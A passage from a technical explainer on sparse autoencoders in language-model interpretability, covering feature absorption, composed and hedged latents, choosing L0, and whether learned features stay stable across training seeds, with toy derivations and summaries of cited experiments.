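Part of this saving comes from letting the child's decoder column grow from length 1 to √2, although decoder columns normally have length 1. Scaling the column back to length 1 multiplies z₂ by √(1 + δ²), so the cost becomes p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀. The cost still falls as δ grows, but only to about 0.221.

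| δ | Parent's latent when both are present | L1 cost, columns free to grow | L1 cost, columns of length one | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.231 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.221 | 0.20 |

The last column stays the same until absorption is complete, so a penalty on the number of active latents would fall only at that point. The L1 penalty falls with every step towards full absorption.

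### Beyond one family of dictionaries

The proof compares dictionaries within a single family, indexed by δ. As Shi and colleagues point out, it does not establish that the best dictionary overall absorbs anything. For this small example, a short argument shows that no dictionary of any width can do better than the fully absorbed one if the constant vector is fixed at zero. If the decoder columns have length one, the latents on an input must add up to at least the length of the reconstruction. The loss on an activation x longer than λ/2 is then at least λ‖x‖ − λ²/4, and a latent that points in the direction of x reaches this minimum. The fully absorbed dictionary has such a latent for w₁ and another for w₁ + w₂. At λ = 0.1, the loss on w₁ + w₂ is 0.139 with absorption and 0.195 with separate latents for parent and child.

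The argument fails for real activations because they contain many features at once, and no dictionary can have a latent for every combination. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, avoids assumptions about the data. He studies an idealised dictionary in which each activation gets its best latent values instead of those an encoder computes, and derives a condition that every local optimum must satisfy.

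In the condition for a pair of latents, each latent's score is its value minus its average, divided by that average, so an inactive latent scores −1. The negative of the cosine between the two decoder directions must lie within the range of scores that one latent takes on inputs where the other is inactive.

Separate latents for parent and child fail this test. Whenever the parent's latent is inactive, the child's is too, so the child's only score is −1, and the test requires their directions to have a cosine of 1. The directions are at right angles, with a cosine of 0. The absorbed pair passes because its directions have a cosine of 0.71 and, with the probabilities above, the child's latent scores between −1 and 19 when the parent's is inactive, a range that includes −0.71. Dorrell summarises the result as a rule that an optimal feature is never active only when another is active.

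The rule depends on the range of the scores, not on how often each occurs, so a single input with the child's latent on and the parent's off would be enough to satisfy it. It therefore gives little information about near-hierarchies, which are probably more common in language than perfect ones. Dorrell also found that real SAEs satisfy his conditions on their training data and increasingly violate them on more distant data, which is some evidence that the idealised theory describes the SAEs people train.

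### Training on known features

Chanin and colleagues tested whether training finds the absorbed solution. They built 50-dimensional activations from four orthogonal features and trained an SAE with four latents. One feature was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the common one, still 5% of the time overall, its latent also included the common feature's direction, and the common feature's latent did not activate on those inputs. The other two latents still matched their features.

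In that experiment every feature had the same strength each time it appeared. When the parent's strength varied, the SAE absorbed it only partly. With both features at strength 1, the child's latent fired at 1.27 and the parent's at 0.22. With the parent at 0.75, the parent's latent was off. These numbers fit the derivation. When the child's strength is 1, a latent value of 1.27 also supplies about 0.78 of the parent, and the parent's latent supplies the remaining 0.22. A latent can add to the reconstruction but not subtract from it, so the parent's latent can't improve the reconstruction when the parent's strength is below about 0.78.

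Imperfect hierarchies gave a weaker version of the same result. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs containing both. The child's latent also added some of the parent's direction to the reconstruction when the parent was absent.

Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in an SAE without an L1 penalty, which instead kept a fixed number of latents per batch, averaging two per input. The test data had twelve features: ten independent ones, each present in 15% of inputs, a parent present in 40%, and a child present in 60% of the inputs that contained the parent. An input contained 2.14 features on average, slightly more than the two latents allowed. Absorbing the parent into the child's latent lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit. Absorption occurred here because it improved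 reconstruction, but the experiment does not show whether it would also occur with an average of three latents per input.

### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues then studied Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, using a property with an obvious right answer, the first letter of a word. Their prompts listed words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activation at the new word whether it starts with that letter. They then took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe and measured how well it picked out words with that letter.

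Each latent was scored by its F1, which combines precision (the share of its firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the words it should fire on that it does fire on). No SAE scored as high as the probes. SAEs with few active latents tended to have letter latents that were precise but missed many words, and SAEs with many active latents had the opposite problem.

One SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, had a latent for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most S words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead. The second latent's decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly. The two latents therefore contributed about the same amount of the S direction, each on its own words.

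Chanin and colleagues then tested which latents affected the model's answer. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured the change in the difference between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

That alone would be weak evidence of absorption. A model might need to identify the word before it can spell it, so removing the latent for "short" would ruin the answer even if the latent held no information about letters. To test this, they removed only the latent's component along the S probe and repeated the ablation, and the effect disappeared. The effect therefore depended on the letter information in the latent's direction.

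Absorption could also explain the uneven results of an experiment meant to make the model name a different first letter by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. On average this worked fairly well with the best SAEs at layers 7 to 9, but the edit succeeded completely on some words and did nothing to others. If absorption had already left the true letter's latent inactive on a word, switching it off would change nothing, and the absorbing latent would still supply the true letter.

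### The absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues built a metric from the case of "short". For each letter, they start with the single best latent and add others as long as each one raises the F1 of a combined classifier by more than 0.03. This collects the latents that ordinary splitting produces. They then take the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of these latents, and estimate the effect of removing each active latent separately. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

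According to Shi and colleagues, the mean absorption rate reached about 0.35 across the Gemma Scope SAEs, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. A wider SAE has more latents for specific words, and each of them can absorb the letter. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

Chanin and colleagues picked the thresholds by looking at examples and say that a wide range of values would work as well, for instance a lead between 0.5 and 3.0. The cosine threshold does little filtering, since roughly one random direction in nine in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space has a cosine above 0.025 with a given probe. They describe it as a way to discard latents that obviously don't match that takes little computation.

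The metric therefore relies mostly on the ablation, and it omits the projection step that made the case of "short" convincing. Some of the words it counts could be ones where the model simply needed to know the word. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how often such false positives occur. But the metric also ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly, so Chanin and colleagues think it probably underestimates absorption. It is hard to say which error is larger, so the trend with width and sparsity is more trustworthy than the level of 0.35.

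The metric also stops working at about layer 18 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has moved information about the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it produces the answer, so removing a latent at the word has no effect. Absorption may continue in later layers, but the metric can't detect it.

SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, uses a version of the absorption test without ablation. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that this version directly measures how much each latent contributes to the probe direction, so it can be used at every layer. However, a latent can contribute to the probe direction without the model using it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a word as fully absorbed if the main latents are off and another latent supplies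 at least 40% of the projection onto the probe. It also extends the test from first letters to families of concepts in GPT-2, although a probe still defines each concept.

### Whether the model has the parent feature

Absorption misrepresents the model only if the parent is one of the model's own features, and the activations alone can't show whether it is. In the derivation, the three activations 0, w₁ and w₁ + w₂ also fit a model with no hierarchy, which has one feature for "short" and another for S words other than "short". These two features never occur together, and their directions happen to have a cosine of 0.71. If the model works this way, the absorbed dictionary is exactly right and the one with separate parent and child latents is wrong. A probe can't distinguish the two cases, because researchers train it on labels for the parent and it would find the shared component either way.

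Wide SAEs split latents such as the one for base64 without keeping a general one. Dorrell argues that this does not show that networks lack hierarchies, since an optimal dictionary would split these latents even if the network had a hierarchy. By the same reasoning, absorption in a dictionary does not show that the network has one.

The projection experiment on "short" is better evidence, because it tested what the model used. The probe direction came from S words in general, and removing it from the "short" latent eliminated the latent's effect on the answer. Gemma-2-2B therefore seems to read the first letter of "short" from much the same direction as the first letter of other S words. If so, the parent feature is real in this case, and the S latent captures only part of it. But this is one latent in one SAE, and the prompts asked the model for the property that the probe measured. A parent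 like "math" may be a looser grouping that exists mainly in the researcher's labels.

Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, offers some evidence about other concepts, although he uses "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a parent such as "fruit" and children such as "apple" and "pear" collapse into one shared direction. Suppose k children are active, each active latent incurs a penalty λ, and α is the scale of what distinguishes each child. The shared direction alone then gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), which is 0.375 for three active children and α = 0.5. A heavy enough penalty can therefore make the optimal dictionary drop the children, whereas in the derivation above the parent's latent stops firing in cases where the child's latent fires.

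Zhang also intervened on language-model activations. Adding a family's shared direction raised the model's scores for words naming the parent category, reversing its sign lowered them, and random directions had no effect. But the children's own directions had similar effects. This supports the claim that the model uses the small subspace spanned by the family, but leaves open whether the parent has its own direction within it.

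A sharper test would be to edit the parent's direction on a child and on other members of the category. If the parent is a separate feature, replacing the S direction with the T direction should change the first letter the model gives for "short" as readily as for "sand", without changing its answers about what either word means. If "short" is a feature with its own direction that merely overlaps with the S direction, the edit should also disturb other things the model does with the word.

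### Finding gaps without a probe

To train a probe, a researcher must name the property in advance and collect labelled examples of it. This is easy for first letters but much harder for most concepts people hope to find with SAEs.

Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for absorption in the SAE's weights. In the derivation at full absorption, the parent's latent has encoder direction w₁ − w₂ and decoder direction w₁, which have a cosine of 0.71. If the latent stops firing for n children at right angles to one another, the cosine falls to 1/√(1 + n), or 0.5 for three children. A latent whose encoder and decoder directions differ greatly might therefore fail to fire on some inputs that contain its feature.

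Such differences are common, though. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured the cosine between each latent's encoder and decoder directions in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and found a mean of about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. The mean was lower still at every depth in SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. A latent that had absorbed one child would not stand out in any of these SAEs. The two directions can also differ without absorption, because the encoder has to avoid picking up other features whose directions overlap with the one it detects.

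Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test a latent's recall directly. They collect 15 texts on which the latent fires, ask a language model to write ten similar ones, and count how many of the new texts activate it. They never describe the latent in words, so a bad description cannot cause a low score. In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, they found 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

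To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare them with the originals without knowing which was which. Of 62 generated texts on which a latent had failed to fire, the judges rated 79% indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of held-out real examples. The average score also fell as SAEs grew wider, as expected from the absorption rate. But the test excludes latents that fire rarely or that stop firing when their examples are shortened. These made up 79% of the latents in the widest SAEs, so the averages for those SAEs describe only a minority of their latents.

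A low score doesn't show that absorption is the cause, since a latent may also miss cases because its threshold is badly placed or because it represents only part of a split feature. A high score doesn't rule out absorption, since a latent that fails to fire on 5% of the cases where it should would still fire on nine or ten of the ten new texts. The language model also imitates only examples on which the latent fired. If the examples for a "math" latent contain no algebra because an algebra latent has absorbed it, the new texts will probably contain little algebra too.

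The two approaches might work better together. In the derivation, the parent's decoder direction stays w₁ no matter how much the child absorbs, so it could replace the probe. When a latent unexpectedly fails to fire on a text, a researcher could check whether some active latent adds a large amount of the inactive latent's decoder direction. Related latents often have similar directions for other reasons, as the split latents for "the" do, so the check would find only possible cases of absorption. The researcher could then test each one with the ablation and projection that Chanin and colleagues ran on "short", if they can find a prompt whose answer depends on the missing property.

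## Composed and merged features

A dictionary can also combine features that the network represents separately. In feature composition, one latent stands for a combination of independent features, such as "red square". The sparsity penalty encourages this when the dictionary has spare latents. In feature hedging, a latent that mainly tracks one feature also contains part of another feature that tends to occur with it. The reconstruction error causes this when the dictionary has too few latents.

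### One latent for a red square

Suppose every activation is the sum of a colour direction (red or blue) and a shape direction (square or circle). All four directions have length one and are at right angles, and the SAE's constant vector is zero. With separate latents for red, blue, square and circle, the SAE reconstructs every input exactly with two latents at 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. With one latent for each of the four combinations, it also reconstructs every input exactly, but the penalty is √2, or about 1.41. For example, the "red square" latent has the direction (red + square)/√2, so a value of √2 reconstructs the whole activation. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combined dictionary. Setting the constant vector to the average activation lowers the two penalties to 1.41 and 1, so the combined dictionary still has the lower one.

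An ordinary encoder can implement the combined dictionary. The "red square" latent must be inactive on red circles and blue squares, which each have one of its two features. The encoder row √2·(red + square) with a bias of −√2 gives √2 for a red square and zero for a red circle or a blue square.

With two colours and two shapes, the separate and combined dictionaries both have four latents, so composition takes no extra width. In general, m colours and n shapes need m + n latents in the separate dictionary and m × n in the combined one. In Leask and colleagues' example of three colours and three shapes, the separate dictionary needs six latents and the combined one needs nine. With fifty of each, they need 100 and 2,500. Composition, like absorption, should therefore become more common as dictionaries grow.

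A dictionary between the two sizes has room to combine only some pairs. In a 2024 post, Demian Till argued that the L1 penalty would push SAEs to learn common combinations of features, possibly in place of rarer features. Suppose there are ten colours and ten shapes, all equally common, and a dictionary with λ = 0.1 already has a separate latent for each. Adding a latent for red squares lowers the loss on a red square by 0.056, the same reduction as in the absorption example. Since one input in a hundred is a red square, the average loss falls by about 0.00056. A latent for an unrelated feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by about 0.9 each time that feature occurs. The "red square" latent therefore lowers the average loss more if the other feature occurs on fewer than about one input in 1,600.

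Till also suspected that composition explains the many latents for "the" in Anthropic's dictionaries. The network might have one feature for the word and others for topics such as topology, and the wide dictionary might have a latent for each sum of the word feature and a topic feature. If the features are orthogonal and equally strong, two sums that share the word feature have a cosine of 0.5, which fits the similar decoder directions of these latents. If he is right, this case of feature splitting revealed no finer features.

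### Toy networks with known features

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested Till's argument on networks small enough to draw. The features came in two categories of two, like the colours and shapes above, and every input contained exactly one feature from each category. The network stored the four features in a two-dimensional hidden layer, with each category on its own axis and its two features pointing in opposite directions. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on that layer.

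When the two features on an input always had the same strength, the SAEs mostly learned diagonal directions, which are combinations of the two features. Only one of the five runs shown found even one separate feature. But a commenter pointed out that, with equal strengths, every activation lies on one of the plane's two diagonals, so none points along an axis. Anders agreed that the dataset's true features were not the ones the post had assumed.

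The SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly when each feature had its own strength, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so that the activations filled a square. The L1 penalty explains this better than the same reader's suggestion that the data vary most along the diagonals, because a uniform square has the same variance in every direction. For an activation (x, y), latents along the axes add up to |x| + |y|, which averages 1. Latents along the diagonals add up to √2 times the larger of |x| and |y|, which averages 0.94. The difference is only 6%, but both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so they differ only in the penalty.

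Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75% of the inputs contained only one feature. More of the SAEs then found the separate features, but no choice of learning rate and λ made this reliable. The penalty probably did not cause the remaining failures. If the network stores the features as before, the average penalty is about 0.63 for four latents along the axes and 0.77 for four along the diagonals. An SAE with four latents that learned the diagonals therefore missed the better solution. Till had found a similar problem with the equal-strength data, where few SAEs learned the exact diagonals that would have minimised the loss. So a composed latent can result from poor optimisation as well as from the objective.

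### Taking latents apart again

Leask and colleagues followed up on their stitching experiments by training an SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE, instead of on activations, to find out whether latents in large dictionaries are combinations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, used about four per direction, and explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions.

Many of the decompositions make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby breaks down into meta-latents that include sports, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. The meta-latents for the Android operating system include mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities, though the last looks more like an association in the training text than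 part of the concept.

To check that these weren't lucky examples, Leask and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write a description of each latent and each meta-latent. For each of 1,000 latents, they gave the model the descriptions of the active meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to choose correctly.

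An explained variance of 55% is far more than chance would give. By a rough estimate, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain less than a tenth of the variance of another random direction in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, so the large dictionary's directions clearly share parts. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

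The meta-SAE leaves 45% unexplained. If the "Einstein" latent were just the sum of a few general features, the meta-SAE should rebuild nearly all of it. The part it misses could be noise, further ingredients beyond the limit of four, or a direction that GPT-2 uses for Einstein in particular.

The more basic objection is that the meta-SAE reconstructs a dictionary's weights without running GPT-2. Its training and the quiz used only decoder directions and written descriptions. Related features might have overlapping directions in GPT-2 itself. "Einstein" would then be a real feature whose direction lies near that of "scientist", and the meta-SAE would find the same decomposition.

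Feature directions can add up even when their effects on the model's output do not. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later layers can make the effects of two features reinforce or suppress each other, which a linear decoder cannot reveal. It therefore removes subsets of latents from an activation and measures how the model's output changes. A similar test for "Einstein" would add the four ingredients to an activation in one run and the latent's full direction in another. If only the full direction made GPT-2 more likely to mention relativity, the latent would have an effect that the four ingredients together do not.

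### Hedging in a narrow dictionary

Composition can join unrelated features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes another way features can be joined, which happens only when they are correlated and the dictionary has too few latents to give each its own.

The simplest case is an SAE with a single latent. Feature f₁ occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with f₂ on another 10%, and f₂ never occurs alone. Both have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles. A latent that points along f₁ reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses f₂ entirely in the second, for an average squared error of 0.100. The best direction is about 0.96f₁ + 0.29f₂, with an average error of 0.070. It is slightly wrong on the common inputs but removes over half of the error on the rare ones. This compromise lowers the average because squared error penalises one large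 miss more than several small ones.

The sparsity penalty does not help here because the mixed latent fires on the same inputs as the pure one. *Feature Hedging* found that adding an L1 penalty did not move the minimum.

With a constant vector, the latent can also include a negative amount of the missing feature. If the latent fires exactly when f₁ is present, its best contribution is the difference between the average activation with f₁ and the average without it, and the constant vector supplies the rest. The table uses the probabilities from the paper's experiments.

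| Relation between f₁ and f₂ | Average f₂ without f₁ | Average f₂ with f₁ | Amount of f₂ in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Positively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Negatively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| f₂ occurs only with f₁ | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |

The trained SAEs followed this pattern. With independent features, the latent matched f₁ and the constant vector contained 0.2 of f₂. In the other three cases, the latent took on some of f₂, with the expected sign. For positively correlated features, a strong enough L1 penalty prevented this mixing, because a latent that includes some of f₂ also fires on inputs that contain only f₂. With two latents, the SAE learned both correlated features correctly.

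Absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder direction correct but makes its encoder miss the feature on some inputs, whereas hedging makes both the encoder and decoder directions wrong. A wider dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption, and a narrower one does the opposite. Matryoshka training, which makes small subsets of the dictionary reconstruct activations alone, reduces absorption but worsens hedging.

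To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and continued training both on the same text. Any old latents that had been carrying parts of the new features should lose those parts once the new latents took over. Hedging degree is how far the old decoder directions shifted towards or away from the new latents, minus the shift for random directions. It fell steeply as the width rose from 128 to 65,536, but never reached zero. In another experiment, a single added latent learned to detect links to CSS files, which control how web pages look. The old latent that lost the largest part of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used in such links.

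Ordinary feature splitting may also raise hedging degree. If a base64 latent is the average of its letter, digit and encoded-text cases, adding a latent for digits would shift the old direction away from digits, even if it was a fair summary of the general property. On a curved feature such as the circle, a new latent would push its neighbours apart. The drop in hedging degree with width is therefore good evidence that narrow dictionaries blend things that wider ones separate, but not that every blend combines unrelated features.

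### Too few latents active at once

A dictionary with a latent for every feature can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that each dictionary has a correct L0, equal to the average number of its features present on an input, rather than L0 merely trading sparsity for accuracy, as is usually assumed.

Suppose an SAE has two latents and can activate only one per input. Feature f₁ occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with f₂ on another 40%. With a separate latent for each feature, the SAE misses f₂ on the second group, and its average error is 0.4. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that tilting the first latent towards f₂, in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4, lowers this to 0.154. The absorbed dictionary from the previous section, with one latent for f₁ and one for f₁ + f₂, makes no error. A tight limit on active latents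 can therefore favor a latent for a whole combination of features as well as one for a partial mixture.

The same pressure appeared in a training experiment with five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the SAE's L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary. The latents for four of the features each gained a component of the fifth, with the same sign as the correlation between the two features.

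With 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every feature when its own L0 was 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent was mixed. At 18, the SAE also found mixed solutions, but many latents stayed correct. When more latents can fire than there are active features, a dictionary can probably reconstruct the same activation in many ways, and the loss does not favour the one that matches the features.

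Their proof that a low L0 causes mixing does not fully explain these results. It covers SAEs without a constant vector. In these SAEs, adding some positive amount of the missing feature always lowers the reconstruction error, even when the two features are independent or negatively correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that negative correlations reverse the direction, but that would require a product of two positive strengths to be negative. The trained SAEs had a constant vector, which probably explains the difference, as in the table above.

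Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the dictionary with the lower error at a given L0. This comparison can then favour the wrong dictionary. At an L0 of 5 in the 50-feature data, the trained, mixed dictionary had an error of 2.73 and the true dictionary had 4.88, so the comparison would have favoured the mixed one.

Mixing also affects attempts to control a model by adding a latent's direction to its activations. If the latent for French poetry includes a negative component of the Harry Potter feature because the two rarely occur together, adding its direction also subtracts some of that feature, and it is unclear what that subtraction means. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this partly explains why such interventions have often disappointed, but they do not test the idea.

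### Looking for the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the decoder alone. If the mixing spreads parts of the same features over many latents, the latents' decoder directions will overlap more. They measure this overlap as the average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of decoder directions. Researchers train SAEs at a range of L0 values and look for the point where this average is lowest, or where it starts to climb steeply as L0 falls.

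In the toy data, the average overlap was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, overlap climbed steeply below an L0 of about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, classifiers limited to a few latents also performed best around that L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the right L0 at about 200 to 250. Most of the public dictionaries they checked on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs, had an L0 below 100. The GPT-2 dictionaries from the stitching experiments were also below 100, though GPT-2 small may need fewer active latents than Gemma.

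The agreement with the classification tasks is the best evidence for the estimate, because the metric doesn't use labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the metric is better at ruling out very low values than at picking the best one. They also note that one L0 may be too high for some latents and too low for others. At an L0 of 750, some Gemma latents seemed purer than at 200, while others were more mixed. This may be less of a problem for JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent learns its own firing threshold. In the toy data, their L0 stayed near the true value for a wide range of penalty weights.

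The correct L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the overlap was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6 instead of 11. On average, about 7.6 of the 25 most frequent features are active at once. An estimate of 200 for one width is therefore not a fixed property of the model, and researchers cannot carry it over to other widths.

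The metric depends on the model's own features having little overlap. If the model gives related features similar directions, the dictionary with the least overlap may not be the most accurate. The metric also detects composition poorly in large dictionaries. In the colour and shape example, the four combined latents have an average overlap of 0.33, against 0 for the separate ones. With fifty colours and fifty shapes, the average overlap of the combined latents falls to 0.02, because most pairs share neither colour nor shape. Random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activation space would have about the same overlap.

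More recent work complicates the advice to raise L0. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) trained SAEs at three widths with 32, 64 or 128 active latents per input, using three random seeds per setting. Going from 32 to 128 active latents lowered the sensitivity of rare features, measured on paraphrased text, by 14.8 percentage points on average, while width made a difference of only about 1.9 points. Reconstruction error fell as active latents increased, from 1.35 to 0.89 at the largest width. The paper attributes the loss of sensitivity to crowding near the cutoff between active and inactive latents, where a small change in wording can switch a latent off.

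The two results may be compatible, because one concerns the directions of latents and the other how reliably they fire. A latent with a mixed direction can still fire reliably on paraphrases, and one with a clean direction can fire erratically if its activation is close to the cutoff. A researcher can't assume that 200 active latents will improve every property of a dictionary. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to either property, since it improves as sensitivity falls and is lower with mixed latents when L0 is too low.

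Researchers still use reconstruction to choose L0. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) tried 8, 16 and 32 active latents per event and chose 16 from reconstruction diagnostics alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think their metric is most useful where labelled tests are scarce, as they are for scientific models like this one. A larger synthetic dataset would also be a harder test of the metric than the 50-feature one. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, some in hierarchies, with a true L0 of 34.

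### Features that the model itself has merged

Calling a mixed latent an error assumes that the model keeps the features separate, but there is no obvious reason for it to do so if they nearly always occur together. The equal-strength data of Anders and colleagues are an extreme case, since the activations contained only the combinations, and the features were separate only in the description of the experiment.

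The arithmetic behind hedging also applies to the model. If a network has only one dimension for f₁ and f₂ in the example above, and must reconstruct both from it linearly, the direction with the lowest average squared error is again 0.96f₁ + 0.29f₂. The network would then have merged the features before anyone trained an SAE, and a latent with that direction would be correct. This is only a possibility, and the toy experiments on hedging and L0 can't test it because they construct the activations from separate features.

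A composed latent could also be correct if the model gives a combination its own direction. The model may do this when it needs to respond to the combination in a way that doesn't follow from its parts, as with "hot dog". An activation for a red square would then contain red, square and an additional part that appears only when both are present. Such a part might be in the share of the "Einstein" direction that the meta-SAE failed to rebuild, though nobody has checked.

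Changing the dictionary while keeping the model fixed provides some evidence. If Gemma-2-2B had stored "rel" and CSS links as a single direction of varying strength, an SAE would have gained nothing by separating them, and the new latent would not have taken part of its direction from the old one. The model's activations must therefore distinguish the two to some extent. A mixture that stays the same at every width and L0 is a better candidate for a merged feature, although a dictionary could also repeat the same mistake.

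The most direct way to check whether a model has merged two features is to compare its activations on texts that contain only one of them. If it has, both kinds of text should shift the activation in the same direction. Otherwise the directions should differ, and altering each separately should have different effects on the output. For features that almost never occur apart, a researcher would have to write such texts by hand, and the model's response to these unusual inputs might not reflect how it handles ordinary ones.

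## Dictionary features across seeds, random networks and random directions

Varying a dictionary's width or L0 shows how much its latents depend on those settings. Researchers also run controls that change the SAE's random starting weights, randomize the network under study, or replace the dictionary's directions with random ones. The starting weights contain no information about the network, so changing them should leave the dictionary much the same. Randomizing the network or the directions removes most of what an SAE is supposed to find, so the dictionary should look clearly worse.

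### Two runs on the same activations

SAE training starts from random weights, and the loss has many local minima, so two runs on the same activations can reach different solutions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed for the starting weights.

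The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing their latents. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs latents one-to-one to maximize their average cosine similarity. They paired the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

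The two Pythia 160M dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Chance matches don't inflate these figures, since two random directions in Pythia 160M's 768 dimensions almost never have a cosine near 0.7. The cosines fell into a high group and a low group, so most latents either had a close counterpart in the other run or had none.

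As Paulo and Belrose trained more SAEs, the share of latents unique to one SAE fell slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a given one still had no counterpart in the other eight. The curve that best fitted the decline levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would stay unique however many SAEs they trained.

Many of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it fired with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other run, with a cosine similarity of about 0.10, fired on short fragments inside words. So a researcher who trains one SAE will probably miss some interpretable latents that another seed would have produced.

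Agreement fell as the dictionary got wider or more latents could fire at once, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier experiments on GPT-2, including those of Leask and colleagues, in which more than 90% of latents recurred, but those dictionaries were smaller and used an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with an L1 penalty than with TopK SAEs, which keep only the K largest latent values, but *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) points out that another group found the opposite. Brzozowski and Chung leave the dispute open, and mention a suggestion that different numbers of dead latents explain part of it.

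A latent that recurs across seeds may still be an artifact, because comparing seeds can reveal accidents of initialization but not mistakes that the objective encourages in every run. On the circular feature from the discussion of splitting, two runs could each place 16 latents around the circle at different starting angles. Every latent in one run would then be within 11.25° of a latent in the other, a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. All 16 would count as shared, even though the boundaries between them fall in different places. Absorption may also recur, because the loss rewards it whatever the seed.

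### Unstable latents inside stable subspaces

Disagreement between seeds is also hard to interpret, because two runs can find the same part of activation space and divide it differently. Suppose three latents in one run point along the axes of a three-dimensional subspace, and three latents in another run point along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets are orthonormal bases for the same subspace, but the highest cosine between latents from different runs is 2/3, so no latents match at a threshold of 0.7.

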